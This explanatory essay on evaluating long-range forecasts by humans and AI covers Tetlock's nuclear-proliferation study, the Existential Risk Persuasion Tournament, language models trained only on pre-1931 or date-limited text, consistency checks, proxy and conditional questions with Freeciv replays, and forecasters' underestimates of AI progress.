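Ranking countries this way is fairly easy, since even people without special training could see that North Korea was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are a stricter test. Across all three periods, a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of new nuclear powers would have scored about 0.08. The specialists scored 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), though both groups beat a forecast of the average frequency.

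Nobody in the study had ever received feedback on a 25-year forecast, yet the specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as accurate at 25 years as at 5. Accuracy fell much faster for border changes, though the wait was just as long. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that "causal regularity" explains the difference. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can list them, while borders change for many different local reasons. If he is right, the subject matters more than the wait, and someone can learn to forecast decades ahead by studying how things work. A language model could in principle learn this way from books, but this study can't show whether any model has.

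The results are also fragile. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of them counted as nuclear specialists. Most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Every success in the nuclear forecasts came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had also built a bomb, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

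AI's accuracy also varies by subject, even over similar periods. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested models on questions from the first seven months of 2025. Without access to news, GPT-5 answered 84% of the geopolitics questions correctly but only 56% of the finance questions. Each group had only 25 questions, so the figures are rough, and some subjects may have had more predictable answers.

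### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger set of human forecasts is now starting to settle. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, with some questions extending to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions out of 172 had settled, according to the institute.

On those 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual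 forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

No AI systems competed in the tournament, so its results don't directly measure their skill, but they do show what a fair comparison over several years would need. A program that looks up a data series and extends it could match or beat individual experts without understanding the subject, so researchers should compare AI forecasts with extended trends as well as with people's forecasts.

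### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on old text and asking it what happened next. One of the largest attempts is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising each one was:

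surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length in bytes

For a 100-byte description, a rise of 0.1 means the model assigns the text about a thousandth of the probability. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913* that surprise also rose after the training cutoff for their own model and others like it. Surprise stayed fairly flat for a modern model trained on text about the later events, so the later descriptions aren't simply harder to predict. Surprise is still a poor measure of forecasting. A model from 1913 may assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast because of the words, even if it would have predicted the event. Levine and colleagues call their test an early attempt and plan to measure how forecasts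 get worse at longer range.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old texts is difficult. Old books can contain modern introductions or carry the wrong date, and talkie turned out to contain information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers. Luo and colleagues instead trained their model on answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents.

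These models are also much weaker than current ones. On a set of easy science questions, Luo and colleagues' model got 43% right and talkie got 56%, while a smaller modern model got 77%. Levine and colleagues think they can collect enough old text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is still far less capable than the systems that match professional forecasters. If such a model forecast badly over twenty years, its general weakness might be the reason. Comparing its two-year and twenty-year forecasts with those of a simple statistical rule would help to separate that weakness from the effect of the longer wait.

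Models with more recent cutoffs could be compared directly with human forecasters. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2022 model could answer the tournament's 38 settled questions today and be scored against the people who answered them in 2022. It would probably do badly, because it has only 1.3 billion parameters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from its own date-limited models as a "conservative lower bound" on how accurate forecasts can be.

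Even a powerful model with a perfect cutoff would have few independent cases. Only nine full decades have passed since the end of 1930, and the same wars and recessions would affect the answers to thousands of ten-year questions about those decades.

### Checking forecasts against one another

Some forecasting mistakes are visible immediately. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong. Yang and colleagues tested models on mutually exclusive outcomes and on outcomes where one includes the other, and report that most models handled both correctly.

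For long-range questions, a useful check is how risk adds up. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year means a 63% chance over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, and others average them and get 1%.

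A forecast that passes this check can still be inaccurate, and correcting one that fails can make it worse. Suppose the true risk is 10% in every five-year period, or 41% over 25 years. A forecaster might wrongly say 50% for the first five years and 60% for all 25. If she kept her first answer and used the formula to correct the second, the second would rise to 97%, much further from the truth. Consistency checks can reveal careless reasoning before the outcome is known, but not whether a forecaster knows anything about the world.

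### Short-term questions in place of long-term ones

Another idea is to look for early signs of the distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and an early sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2028. She would learn little by 2028 if the sign would move her forecast to 11% when it appeared and 9% when it didn't, but a great deal if it would move her forecast to 18% or 2%.

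Good signs of this kind are hard to find, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls them "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Nobody can check the 18% and the 2% before 2100. Cancer researchers could check their substitute for survival against completed trials, but people forecasting human extinction have no such record to use.

The tournament tested a simpler version, which is to trust the long-range views of whoever does best on short-range questions. The early results gave no reason to prefer one side, because forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody yet knows whose views about 2100 are right.

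AI matching people on questions that settle within months is therefore only weak evidence about its forecasts for 2050. The tournament's next questions settle in 2030, when the institute can check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

### Questions that may never have an answer

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether the stock market will crash if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, nobody can score the forecast. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, a researcher has to ask 7,680 such questions to expect 384 of them to settle, and may wait years for each one.

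In the Forecasting Research Institute's test from about 2025, models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand what a condition was, so the result looks more like a failure of understanding than an effect of delay. It also doesn't tell us much about today's systems, since AI improved so much at ordinary forecasting over the following year. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expect gradual improvement as models get more capable, and the institute is preparing a new benchmark.

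A causal question is about what difference the win itself would make. The Democrats might win because the economy is already doing badly, and it might stay weak whoever is in power. A correct conditional forecast would then link their victory to a weak economy even if they did nothing to cause it. As with two treatments for one patient, nobody ever sees both what happens if they win and what happens if they lose.

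An AI could try to get round this by making many conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the country is at war, have 1,024 possible combinations. People couldn't forecast them all, but a program could, and it could then compare combinations that differ only in who won the election. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a fact that affects both the election and the economy.

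The institute plans to study these questions in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can save a game, change one decision and replay both versions many times. If a country goes bankrupt in 60% of 1,000 replays with a new tax and in 45% of 1,000 replays without it, the tax raises the risk by about 15 percentage points, give or take 4. The researcher can then score an AI's forecast of such an effect within hours.

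Replays would also show roughly how likely each outcome was, which no benchmark based on real events can do. Researchers could then measure how close a forecaster comes to the uncertainty ceiling, at least inside the game. But the game is much simpler than the world. To apply the results to reality, researchers would have to assume that AI loses about as much accuracy in the game as it does in reality when it moves from ordinary to causal questions.

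### Forecasts of AI progress

The tournament's biggest misses were about AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge benchmark (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading benchmark (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

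By the superforecasters' numbers, the chance of all four results happening was at most 2.3%, because it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. It would have been about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent, but they weren't, since one surprise about how fast AI was improving could have produced them all.

Forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

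Slow feedback is a poor explanation for forecasters' errors about AI. New benchmark results come out all the time, yet the top forecasters have kept underestimating them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the fault lies in their usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. That works for elections and wars, but it gives low probabilities for things that no machine has ever done. Researchers who simply expected larger models to keep getting better did well, though the same method fails in most other fields.

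This could be a particular problem for AI forecasters. Telling the Future says their main advantage over people is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies. Where those frequencies mislead, using them more thoroughly won't help. Telling an AI to assume that progress will be fast doesn't work either. Experts at the institute said that it then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

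Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews notable earlier predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated AI. It warns that people who publish striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Superforecasters, who start from past frequencies, and enthusiasts, who start from a theory of progress, can easily err in opposite directions about the same year.

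One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. On the Brier score, the superforecasters would be ahead by only 0.008 if the answer is no, while the experts would be ahead by 0.152 if it is yes.
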